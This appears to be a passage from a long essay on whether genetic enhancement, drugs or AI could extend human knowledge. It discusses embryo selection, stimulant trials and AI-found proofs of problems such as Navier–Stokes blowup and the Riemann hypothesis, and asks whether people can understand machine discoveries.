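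The law is a further obstacle. Since 2015 the US Congress has used its annual spending laws to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. British law forbids implanting an edited embryo, and China made it a crime in 2021. Even so, in 2025 the start-up Preventive announced that it had raised $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be safe, and another company, Manhattan Genomics, started with a similar purpose. Both say they want to prevent disease, but tools that could make many safe edits for that purpose would also make it easier to edit for intelligence.

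Editing genes in adults' brains would let people choose for themselves and avoid the wait for a child to grow up. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic upper limit for the gain is 2 or 3 standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points, though he introduces his comparison of methods as a "table of made-up numbers". Many genes that matter for intelligence act while the brain is developing, so changing them in a 40-year-old might have little effect. The editor would also have to reach a large share of the brain's billions of cells without harming them. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with an editor designed to correct a faulty letter in the DNA of his liver cells. But the liver is much easier to reach than the brain, and he needed only one correction.

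Benson-Tilsen also discusses a general reason for pessimism, which he calls Algernon's law. A simple change to the brain that made people more intelligent without any drawbacks would probably have evolved already. He thinks there are several ways around this. For example, a brain that needs more energy would have been a serious disadvantage to a hungry hunter-gatherer, but hardly matters to someone with plenty of food. Natural selection also favors reproduction rather than intellectual abilities such as proving theorems. The law is therefore a reason to look for hidden drawbacks, but it does not prove that large gains are impossible.

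### Drugs

Adults can already take stimulants such as methylphenidate, often sold as Ritalin, and modafinil, a treatment for excessive sleepiness. Researchers have tested both drugs on healthy people.

In 2020 Carl Roberts and colleagues combined the results of trials that gave healthy adults a single dose of one of three drugs and tested their thinking. Methylphenidate improved performance by 0.21 of a standard deviation and modafinil by 0.12, while amphetamine had no clear overall effect. On an IQ test, the methylphenidate improvement would equal about 3 points, and it would wear off with the drug.

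Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues used harder problems in 2023. They asked 40 healthy adults to fill an imaginary knapsack with the most valuable items they could without exceeding a weight limit. Each participant tried the task separately on methylphenidate, modafinil, dextroamphetamine and a placebo. The drugs made people spend longer and try more moves, but their solutions were worse on average. Participants who did well on the placebo tended to fall below average on a drug, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to improve the best thinkers with these drugs.

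A 2017 trial with 39 chess players was a little more encouraging. Players on methylphenidate or modafinil thought for longer about their moves and lost more games by running out of time. After the researchers adjusted for those losses, the drugs seemed to improve their play. A scientist without a time limit might benefit in the same way. But all these drugs mainly help people to stay awake or keep trying, and none of the trials suggests that they give people ideas they couldn't have had otherwise.

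### Waiting for the children to grow up

A child whose parents select her embryo at the end of 2026 will be born in 2027, turn 18 in 2045 and begin research around 2050. Iterated selection would take longer. If scientists learned to make human eggs and sperm from stem cells in 2033 and spent the next five years on ten rounds of selection, the first children would be old enough for graduate school in the early 2060s.

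The delay would also slow the development of the technology. Geneticists might have to wait 20 years to find out whether children with very high scores were as intelligent as predicted, and longer to see whether they developed schizophrenia or dementia. They could save time by starting the next group of children before those results were in, but they would repeat any mistakes they had made with the first.

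Uptake limits the effect further. Of the roughly 3.6 million babies born in America each year, about 100,000 are conceived through IVF. If all their parents used selection and the children gained the full 7 points, the number with an IQ above 145 would rise from about 135 to 565. This increase is about fourfold because small shifts in an average have large effects at the extremes. But nearly 5,000 such children are already born in the country each year, so the total would rise by only about 9 per cent.

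MIRI's *New Paper*, which gives the abstract of a preprint by Shulman and Bostrom, says that embryo selection alone would probably not have drastic effects over the next 50 years, although large effects could build up over several generations. Public attitudes might affect how quickly this happens. *Iterated embryo selection* cites surveys in which between 13 and 28 per cent of people approved of selecting embryos for intelligence, but approval of IVF was also low before the first IVF baby was born in 1978, and then rose dramatically.

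### What a higher IQ is worth to science

A gain of 7 or 11 points would matter little for knowledge if all scientists above some level of intelligence were equally likely to make discoveries. The best evidence that they are not comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley started at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. Its researchers identified 12- and 13-year-olds who did exceptionally well on the SAT, a test designed for university applicants, and have followed thousands of them for decades.

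All the main groups were in about the top 1 per cent for their age. But as adults, people from the top quarter of that 1 per cent were several times as likely as those from the bottom quarter to have a doctorate, publish scientific research or hold a patent. The two quarters' ranks convert to IQ scores only about 11 points apart, close to the gain in Shulman and Bostrom's example. In 2013 Harrison Kell, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow reported on 320 people who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 before they were 13. Of these, 44 per cent had doctorates by the age of 38, compared with about 2 per cent of American adults.

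High scorers may have had other advantages, such as ambitious parents or places at better universities. To reduce this problem, Gregory Park, Lubinski and Benbow compared participants with the same level of degree, and found that those with higher childhood scores in mathematics still produced more scientific publications and patents. The study cannot show that raising a child's score would have the same effect, because the researchers only observed differences in ability. Some of the rewards are also limited in number, so a university with one post to fill would still hire only one applicant even if all of them became more intelligent.

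Patents and publications also fall far short of the discoveries inflationists want. A few hundred more people with exceptional mathematical ability would probably solve some problems sooner. But they would only have a more favourable combination of the kinds of genetic variants found in people alive today, so nothing in the study suggests that they could form the concepts Colin McGinn thinks humans cannot form.

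Iterated selection might produce people well outside the present range of intelligence, about whom we have no evidence. Benson-Tilsen's goal is to create many people 7 standard deviations above average, with IQs of about 205. On a normal distribution, only about one person in a trillion would be that intelligent, and only about a hundred billion people have ever lived. IQ is a ranking, so a score of 205 means only that someone would be more intelligent than nearly everyone in an imaginary population. Psychologists could not check the score by comparing that person with enough others of similar ability. We would have to wait and see what such people discovered to learn whether they could understand things we cannot.

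## What AI has added to knowledge so far

Any child selected as an embryo for intelligence is still far too young to do research. In 2026, AI systems working with unenhanced people answered several of the most famous open questions in mathematics. AI systems have contributed much less to medicine, where evidence comes slowly, and philosophers have not yet accepted an AI system's answer to any of their oldest questions.

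The main mathematical results come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. People still have to confirm that the statement proved in Lean is the one they care about, but they don't have to take the reasoning on trust.

### Fluids that reach infinite speed

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to the motion of fluids. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and forecasters use them to predict the weather. For about 90 years mathematicians had tried to find out whether the equations allow a smooth flow to reach infinite speed in a finite time, which they call a blowup. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* compares it to water circling a drain and spinning ever faster as it nears the centre. Real water cannot reach infinite speed, so a blowup would reveal a case where the equations stop describing a real fluid.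 In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that a blowup is possible. The fluid starts at rest, and a smooth outside force sets it moving. It forms a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches, and the centre shrinks as it speeds up, which keeps the total energy finite. The problem requires the force to stay smooth because an infinite force could easily produce infinite speed. In the solution, the terms for acceleration, pressure, momentum and viscosity become enormous but cancel so exactly that a smooth force is enough.

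OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company found the proof using agents, which were copies of an unreleased model that could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message one another.

1. Staff gave different groups of agents different official versions of the problem. Some groups tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth, and others looked for a blowup.
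2. Nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on an easier problem, the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. They found a blowup that needed no outside force.
3. Staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler solution.
4. Staff used another AI tool to collect the most useful ideas from each group, then used them to guide the agents' further work.
5. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof, 88 hours after the first agents had started. Another model took 17 hours to write it in Lean and check it.

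Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours would put in 880,000 hours, or 440 working years of 2,000 hours each. The actual total was lower, because many of the agents joined partway through. But agents write much faster than people, so an hour of an agent's time produces more text than an hour of a person's. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens, the fragments of words that language models work with, or roughly 100 billion words. Someone typing 120 words a minute would need nearly 7,000 working years to produce as much. OpenAI told reporters that a customer would have paid about $15 million for a similar effort.

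OpenAI's staff chose the problem and decided which results to pass on, but the agents found the proof. Human mathematicians may have contributed more than this suggests, because Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already developed a way to construct blowups with an outside force. Terence Tao (2026), a mathematician at UCLA, explained on the social network Mastodon that their method starts with a flow and repeatedly adds small ripples to it. The larger motions amplify each set of ripples until it dominates the flow, and then the process begins again at a finer scale. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University used this method, with a lot of help from AI, to prove that solutions of the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth force.

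OpenAI began its project after hearing a rumour about the pair's work. Buckmaster was suspicious because almost nobody else was using an outside force, and because he had put drafts into OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI says that none of its staff or agents saw the work before it was public, though it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. The official problem includes versions with a force, and OpenAI gave these to some of its agents, so the agents could have thought of using one without the rumour. The two sides also disagree about how similar the proofs are. Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* says the broad approach is the same, while OpenAI says its proofs differ significantly from the pair's. If the approach did come from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, then the most original idea came from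 people, and the AI did the enormous amount of work needed to complete it.

On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster proved a stronger result, that a fluid's own motion can cause a blowup with no outside force. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that the pair used AI heavily and followed one of the routes that experts had expected to work. A computer first builds an approximate solution that repeats the same pattern at smaller and smaller scales. The mathematicians then prove that an exact solution lies close to it. Alpöge and Buckmaster also wrote a readable proof of the same result for the Euler equations with Matei Coiculescu.

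### The Riemann hypothesis

On the same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which many mathematicians considered the most important unsolved problem in their subject. The hypothesis concerns the prime numbers, which can be divided only by themselves and 1. Primes become rarer among larger numbers, and a standard formula estimates how many lie below any given number. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the formula overestimates this by 38,263. If the hypothesis is true, the error can never grow much faster than the square root of the number. For a trillion, it guarantees an error of no more than about 1.1 million, or 0.003 per cent of the total. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859 as a statement about where the related zeta function equals zero.

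Alpöge worked with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and published the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Mathlib, a large library of mathematics in Lean, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that specialists had vetted. Dozens of people ran the code, two tools confirmed that it proved exactly this statement, and several independent programs checked the reasoning. The proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a larger family of functions.

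Alpöge explained who did what in a letter that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof derives from Sergei Stepanov's argument for a simpler version of the problem, in which polynomials replace whole numbers. Stepanov limited the number of points of a certain kind by constructing a polynomial with a repeated zero at each one. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a fivefold zero at each point, there can be at most 20 points. Repeated zeros are easy to detect by differentiating the polynomial, but whole numbers cannot be differentiated.

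Alpöge knew a simplified setting where two quite different ideas worked together, and he steered Claude towards the matching situation in the real problem. They looked at chains of "theta lifts", operations that turn one kind of highly symmetrical function into another, because each link could serve the same purpose as a repeated zero. For a sum of length *X*, Claude proposed a chain of √*X* links. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians, and he said Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

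Claude and Alpöge also had recent work to build on. On 6 October OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement about the zeta function's zeros. Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* quotes the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating, who had never expected to see even that result in his lifetime. Alpöge's timeline runs from OpenAI's announcement to 16 November, less than six weeks later.

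Alessandro Maria Masullo may have been on the way to a proof without AI. He has written a draft of more than 900 pages, but he says it is far from ready. If he succeeds, he will have shown that an unenhanced human could make this discovery, and that AI only made it sooner.

### Linear programming and other results

Suppose a bakery wants the most profitable mix of bread and cakes, with limited flour, labour and oven time. Linear programming is the mathematics of such choices. The possible plans form a flat-sided shape with one dimension for each product, and at least one of the best plans lies at a corner. The simplex method, which businesses have used since the 1940s, searches for such a plan by moving along the edges from corner to corner.

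In 1957 Warren Hirsch suggested that in a shape with *n* sides and *d* dimensions, any two corners are at most *n* − *d* edges apart. A cube has six sides and three dimensions, and its opposite corners are three edges apart. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but it exceeded Hirsch's limit by only about 5 per cent. Mathematicians then asked whether the distance could be much greater, or whether some polynomial in *n* and *d*, such as *n*<sup>2</sup>*d*, always sets a limit. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI published a proof that no polynomial does.

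The simplex method, as textbooks describe it, therefore cannot be efficient for every problem, however it chooses its next edge. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Sophie Huiberts expects little practical effect, because real software does not follow the edges exactly and because an AI system told her that the smallest shape in OpenAI's construction has a number of dimensions written as 1 followed by 10<sup>19</sup> zeros.

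OpenAI also published a "strongly polynomial" algorithm for linear programming. Efficient methods have existed since 1979, but their guaranteed limit on the number of arithmetic steps grows with the number of digits in the data. If a bakery recorded the price of flour to ten decimal places instead of two, these methods might need more steps to plan its production. The new algorithm's limit depends only on the numbers of products and constraints. Huiberts called these the two big open problems in optimisation.

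*OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI has not disclosed how much its researchers guided the model that disproved the conjecture. More is known about earlier attempts by people. In 2010 the mathematician Gil Kalai invited others to work on the conjecture through Polymath, a series of online collaborations, and in 2015 he did the same for a question about "sunflowers", a pattern among sets. Neither group succeeded. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) reports that OpenAI answered both questions on the same day. Polymath was close to what Vernor Vinge meant by amplifying a group's intelligence with a network, though its members were volunteers with other work to do.

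The table lists some of the other questions that AI systems answered in 2026.

| Question | Answer | Month |
|---|---|---|
| Is a grid nearly the best way to arrange points so that as many pairs as possible are the same distance apart? | No, other arrangements do much better | May |
| In the worst case, does the time needed to solve certain logical puzzles grow exponentially with their size? | No | October |
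| Do waves become as smooth, on average over time, as Christopher Sogge conjectured in 1991? | Yes | October |
| How many sets of *k* objects can there be before some three form a sunflower, in which every pair shares exactly the same objects? | At most a fixed number raised to the power *k* | November |
| Is there an efficient way to find the best strategy in a two-player game of chance in which nothing is hidden? | Yes | November |

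OpenAI released 706 significant results at once in October, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Few will change anyone's daily life, but one corrects a widespread belief about what computers can do, known as the exponential time hypothesis. The hypothesis concerned formulas whose variables are each true or false. With 100 variables, there are about 10<sup>30</sup> combinations to try. Shortcuts exist, but computer scientists assumed that in the worst case the work must still grow exponentially as variables are added. Infobae's *OpenAI asegura que un modelo sin publicar refutó una hipótesis matemática* (2026) explains that hundreds of papers relied on this assumption. An OpenAI model found a faster algorithm, and a version in Lean was ready a day later.

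Some limits that seem to apply to every possible reasoner are therefore only limits of the methods people have found. Alan Turing's result about the halting problem is different because he proved it, whereas nobody had proved the exponential time hypothesis.

### Open-ended research

AI systems do best when a computer can check their work. In mathematics, users can ask for thousands of proofs and keep the one that passes. Few other subjects have anything like the proof checker Lean. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks that can be verified and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to transform society, but at a pace set mainly by how quickly people and organisations change.

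An experiment at the research group Epoch AI supports them. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. Graders compared the results by hand with the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and no model met it on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

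That last weakness could be especially harmful without an outside check like Lean, which a mathematician can use to test a model's proof. A model that prefers its own mediocre report to a better one has no reason to improve it. However, these results come from one organisation's work, and two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business professor Ethan Mollick describes trying Fable 5.2 on a wider range of tasks. When he asked it to start a business, it considered 22 ideas, chose a service for equipment sales representatives, and read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to produce its first issues. He concluded that it was almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, but still fell well behind in important parts of many of them.

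According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. A physicist could work on both without a laboratory, much as a mathematician would.

### Medicine

One of AI's greatest successes has been in biology, where Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape of a protein from its chemical sequence. Two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold was trained on more than 100,000 protein structures that biologists had worked out over several decades. It got far more out of this evidence than people had, but it could not have done so without the biologists' work.

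Drugs also need new evidence. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a protein to target in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, and to design a molecule, rentosertib, to block that protein. This took about 18 months. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, published in 2025, the 18 who took 60 milligrams once a day could on average breathe out about 98 millilitres more air at the end than at the start, while patients on a placebo could breathe out about 20 millilitres less. The groups were too small, and the trial too short, to show whether the drug helps people live longer.

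Insilico Medicine treated the first patient in a larger Phase 3 trial on 9 September 2026 (*Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3*). The lead investigator expects approval to take three or four years if the trial goes well. Human testing, which began in late 2021, would then have taken about eight or nine years. Even if AI had designed the molecule in a day, the drug would reach patients less than two years sooner.

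### Philosophy

Colin McGinn based his argument for cognitive closure on philosophy, and AI has yet to do anything in that field comparable to its work in mathematics. Researchers have tested whether AI can write as philosophers do, which is much easier than solving their problems. In 2023 Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser trained a version of GPT-3 on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett and the model the same ten questions, then had 25 experts on Dennett try to pick out his answer to each from a set that included four of the model's. The experts succeeded 51 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. The model was imitating views Dennett already held, so it could have fooled every expert without adding anything to philosophy.

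In a 2025 study by Danica Dillion and colleagues, Americans rated GPT-4o's answers to readers' moral dilemmas as slightly more moral, thoughtful and correct than those in *The Ethicist*, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. This is evidence that people liked the model's advice, but the advice could still be wrong. GPT-4o is also much weaker than today's models, which could no doubt do better on the same test.

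A better model would still have no agreed test to pass in philosophy. It could write a thousand theories of consciousness, and one of them might be true, but philosophers could judge them only by argument, which has not brought them to agree on human theories either. AI's lack of success in philosophy is therefore poor evidence that machines cannot think of the answers.

### Speed, breadth or a new kind of thought

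AI has so far helped most with two barriers to human knowledge, the shortage of time and the burden of having too much to learn. The Navier–Stokes agents did centuries' worth of work in under four days. The discovery about pairs of points at the same distance shows how AI can combine knowledge from different fields. Paul Erdős had believed that grids were nearly the best arrangement for producing many such pairs. OpenAI's model found a better one by using a method from algebraic number theory to construct lattices in many dimensions, then projecting them onto a plane, much as a solid object casts a flat shadow.

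Rambler's *ИИ опроверг знаменитую геометрическую гипотезу 80-летней давности* quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying that the necessary ideas were already in the literature, though combining them took some ingenuity. Samuel Mansfield, also quoted there, thought that few geometers knew enough number theory and that people had hardly considered that Erdős might be wrong. The model could succeed here by drawing on detailed knowledge of both fields and trying an unpopular idea. Will Sawin, who had first doubted that its method would work, soon used the same technique to improve the result.

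The Riemann hypothesis is a harder case. Tao told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in March 2026 that solving such a problem would need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had linked. In October he still suggested that it needed something beyond current AI and might be solved around 2050. The proof came 35 days later, so either current AI was more original than he thought or the problem didn't need as much originality.

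The evidence so far fits both explanations. Claude's chain of theta lifts surprised a specialist who had been working on the problem with it, and Alpöge calls some of the underlying ideas new. But Tao's first impression was that the proof uses the full power of modern developments in arithmetic geometry and the Langlands programme, a network of links between number theory and symmetrical functions. People had spent decades building both fields. Understanding AI reports that the proof is too long and rough for anyone to say yet whether its ideas will be useful elsewhere.

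Even a new idea could be one that humans are able to form. People posed all of these problems using concepts they understood. Alpöge's proof depends directly only on Mathlib, which people wrote, and Lean accepts a new definition only if it is built from earlier ones. So a person could in principle trace any concept in the proof back to familiar mathematics, even if it took a lifetime. A machine with concepts that we cannot form might be unable to express them in Lean.

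David Deutsch could therefore accept all these results as the work of minds that found sooner what people would eventually have found. McGinn could accept them too, because he never included prime numbers or fluids among his mysteries. But the results do count against the view that machines trained on human writing could only repeat it, because nobody had written down a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for Claude to copy.

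### Hassabis's test

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has proposed a test of artificial general intelligence, which he defines as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Researchers would train an AI system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Albert Einstein completed in 1915. This would require more than solving a problem people have already stated. *The Free Press Journal* described the proposal in *'It's Soon'* (2026).

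Much of what Einstein needed for general relativity was available by 1911. He had already realised that a person falling freely feels no weight, so gravity and acceleration have the same effects locally. Astronomers knew that the point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts 43 arcseconds, or about a hundredth of a degree, more each century than Newton's theory predicts. Mathematicians had worked out how to describe curved spaces. But nobody had combined these to explain gravity as the curvature of space and time. Einstein predicted in 1911 that starlight would bend as it passed the Sun, but his figure was half the correct one.

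A system that passed this test would have formed a new concept of gravity instead of using the old one to answer a question. This would largely settle the worry that machines trained on human writing can never go beyond the concepts in that writing. It would not show that a machine can have thoughts that humans cannot, because Einstein formed this concept with an ordinary human brain.

Failure would be harder to interpret. Far less writing survives from before 1911 than companies use to train models today, so the system might fail because it had too little training data, even if the same design could produce original ideas with more. Researchers would also have to remove every preface and footnote added later to the old books, and avoid questions that hint at the answer, such as whether space might be curved.

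A fair test would also have to limit the number of attempts. Ten thousand agents might produce thousands of theories of gravity. Modern physicists could easily pick out the right one because they already know it, but nobody in 1911 could have done so. The system would have to choose one theory itself and explain from the evidence of the time, such as Mercury's orbit, why it was better than the rest.

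## Whether people could understand what a greater mind discovers

Physicists could judge a machine's derivation of general relativity because they already understand the theory. If a discovery were new to everyone, people might have excellent reasons to believe it and still not understand it.

In mathematics, people can already confirm a result without understanding its proof. In 2026 a mathematician received a 12-page proof that an AI system had written, refused to read it, and asked for a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Four hours later he had 1,076 lines of code. In less than five minutes, he confirmed that the theorem was stated correctly and ran the code. He then knew that a counterexample existed, though he had not followed the argument.

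Philosophers distinguish knowing that something is true from understanding why. People know most things only in the first way, through testimony from others. Almost everyone who knows that smoking causes cancer learned it from a doctor, a teacher or a newspaper. This counts as good knowledge because it originally came from people who studied the evidence and can explain it. If a machine found a truth that no human could grasp, people could still learn from the machine that it was true, but nobody would understand why.

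### Understanding as the aim

In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), the topologist William Thurston argued that mathematicians succeed when they help people understand mathematics and think about it more clearly. His example was the four-colour theorem, which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 with a huge computer calculation. The theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. The proof was controversial, but Thurston thought that few people doubted it and that they wanted to understand it as well as know the theorem was true. He compared them to beginners who print out the first 10,000 prime numbers and then realise that they didn't want a list.

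Thurston had learned this from experience. As a young man he quickly proved several dramatic theorems about foliations, a subject in geometry. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising each other to avoid the field because he was "cleaning it out". He believed that plenty of interesting questions remained, but his papers assumed so much background that newcomers could not enter the field, and he had given answers to people who wanted to understand the subject themselves and get some credit. When he moved to another field, he sent notes on how he thought about it to about 1,200 people. A machine that proved theorems much faster than Thurston, but explained them no better than his early papers did, might drive mathematicians out of many fields.

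*Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that readers often forget he was also defending himself. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had cited one of his major results as an example of "grand insight" whose proof was never fully published. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, they replied that a mathematician of such extraordinary power should be careful about extrapolating from his own experience to the needs of others. That is a fair warning about how much proof other people need, but it doesn't count against his claim that a complete proof can leave people wanting something more.

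Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, applies Thurston's view to AI. He calls human understanding the product of mathematics, and theorems and proofs its "residue". Machines can now produce theorems and proofs easily, but each person who learns the subject has to develop the understanding anew. He distinguishes a science, which gives explanations, from an oracle, which gives answers.

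### When results are enough

Someone with cancer would hardly refuse an effective drug just because no biochemist could explain it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane discovered how it reduces inflammation. *Math after AI* (2026) similarly argues that anyone who cares about the applications of mathematics cannot refuse discoveries made with AI. Zeilberger (2026) goes much further in *Opinion 196*. He expects machines to do all non-trivial mathematics very soon, while people prove theorems for fun, apart from perhaps 50 professionals who compete in tournaments.

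Understanding a result is useful in practice because it lets people adapt it. An engineer who knows why a bridge stands up can change the design for a wider river. But if she could always ask a machine for another design, she would have less need to understand the first. The practical case for understanding therefore weakens as machines become more reliable and easier to consult.

Bare answers would be useful even in philosophy. If a machine could reliably tell us whether lobsters feel pain, people would have good reason to treat lobsters differently, even if nobody could follow its theory of consciousness. But it would be hard to know whether the machine was reliable. Doctors can test a machine's drugs in trials, and mathematicians can run its proofs through Lean. Scientists could compare a theory of consciousness with what people report about their own pain, but lobsters can't report anything,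 and a theory that was right about humans might be wrong about lobsters. A list of correct answers would also disappoint an inflationist, because Walker and Torres wanted philosophers to see how everything fits together.

The philosopher Paul Humphreys thought that science had already begun to exceed human abilities. In his 2004 book *Extending Ourselves*, he compared the way computers extend human reasoning to the way telescopes extend the senses. He later called a process "epistemically opaque" to someone who does not know every step that bears on whether its result is right. The process is essentially opaque if that person's nature makes it impossible to know all those steps. For example, no meteorologist could follow all the arithmetic behind a weather forecast.

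Humphreys described two possible futures. In one, people and machines do science together, and somebody has to put the machines' results into a form people can understand. In the other, machines do science by themselves, and the results don't have to be understandable to people. Weather forecasting belongs to the first, and it is a fairly easy case because meteorologists understand the physics that the computer applies and can compare its predictions with the weather. A greater mind might use principles that we did not understand, and then we could judge its results only by its record of success.

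### What Lean provides

The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 17 million lines. Someone who spent a minute on each would need more than 140 working years to finish. The whole proof is therefore opaque in Humphreys's sense to anyone who tries to read it line by line, although a person could learn to understand any one line.

Lean can check all of a formal proof. Thurston observed that mathematicians are not very good at checking whether a proof is formally correct, though they are good at sensing where an argument is weak. He considered formal proofs out of reach and mostly irrelevant "for the present", but they are now within reach. Cook (2026) writes in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that formal proofs were excruciatingly tedious to write until recently, but OpenAI has published one together with its conventional proof.

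Lean guarantees that a theorem follows from the definitions and axioms in the code, but Collas points out that it cannot check whether the definitions mean what people intended. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), a statement endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, also warns about errors in translating between human concepts and code. Rute (2025) wrote on a forum for Lean users that axioms need checking too, and that many AI-written proofs would not even run. Lean accepts an axiom without proof, so a careless author could assume the statement they needed to prove.

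A person who has ruled out these errors knows that the theorem is true. She cannot learn from Lean which of the 17 million lines contain the main idea, or whether the idea would work on another problem.

### Reading proofs by AI

In *Even more on AI and math*, a researcher describes trying to read an AI system's solution to one of their own open problems. The proof looked well written, but it gave little intuition and introduced a lot of notation. The researcher thought finding a new proof would be easier than working through this one, though it did help to know which way the answer went. They also suspected that most human mathematicians would have stopped at some point and looked for something simpler.

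In *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers worries about what would happen if nobody did this reading. He imagines a pandemic that kills every mathematician and nobody else. The libraries would survive, but it would take decades for anyone to learn how to use them. AI might have a similar effect if people no longer saw a reason to spend years becoming experts. The mathematical literature would grow enormously, but almost all of it would go unread, as forgotten papers do today.

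Gowers would therefore give most of the credit for an AI-generated proof to whoever digests and explains it, and less to the person who typed in the problem. In *Blackboards, chessboards and AIs*, Dahlgren quotes a prediction that mathematicians will stop counting a proof that no one has digested as a solution, just as people don't count raw ingredients as a meal.

AI systems may also be able to explain discoveries to people. Gowers sees no reason why a future version of ChatGPT couldn't ask about a reader's background and tastes and then write the ideal textbook for that reader. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, reports that AI has already helped him better understand ideas that interest him. Gowers also praises the human mathematicians who explained OpenAI's solution to the problem about pairs of points at the same distance.

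The difficulties that mathematicians reported in 2026 therefore came from proofs that were long, ugly or badly explained. None of these mathematicians had found a proof containing an idea that humans could not learn, so their experience is weak evidence about whether such ideas exist.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Chess offers a more direct test, because AlphaZero learned the game without seeing any human play. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that AlphaZero still developed many of the concepts that people use. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people did not have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

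They searched for the concepts in three steps:

1. They compared the sequence of moves AlphaZero preferred in a position with worse sequences it had considered, and looked for a pattern in its neural network that consistently separated the two. Each such pattern was a candidate concept.
2. They used examples of each concept to train an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, and kept the concept only if this student then did better on new examples. The step eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
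3. They eliminated another 27.1 per cent of the remainder because the patterns fitted human games too well to count as new.

Of every 1,000 candidates, 17 or 18 would remain. Each grandmaster received puzzles based on three or four of the remaining concepts. The grandmasters first solved one set of puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles that used the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

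| Grandmaster | Correct before studying AlphaZero's solutions | Correct afterwards, on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved it two squares further, let Black chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Black's pawn move weakened the defence of the king, although AlphaZero's detour looks like a waste of time. Several moves later, AlphaZero could give up its queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position, whereas the same sacrifice would have lost without the pawn move.

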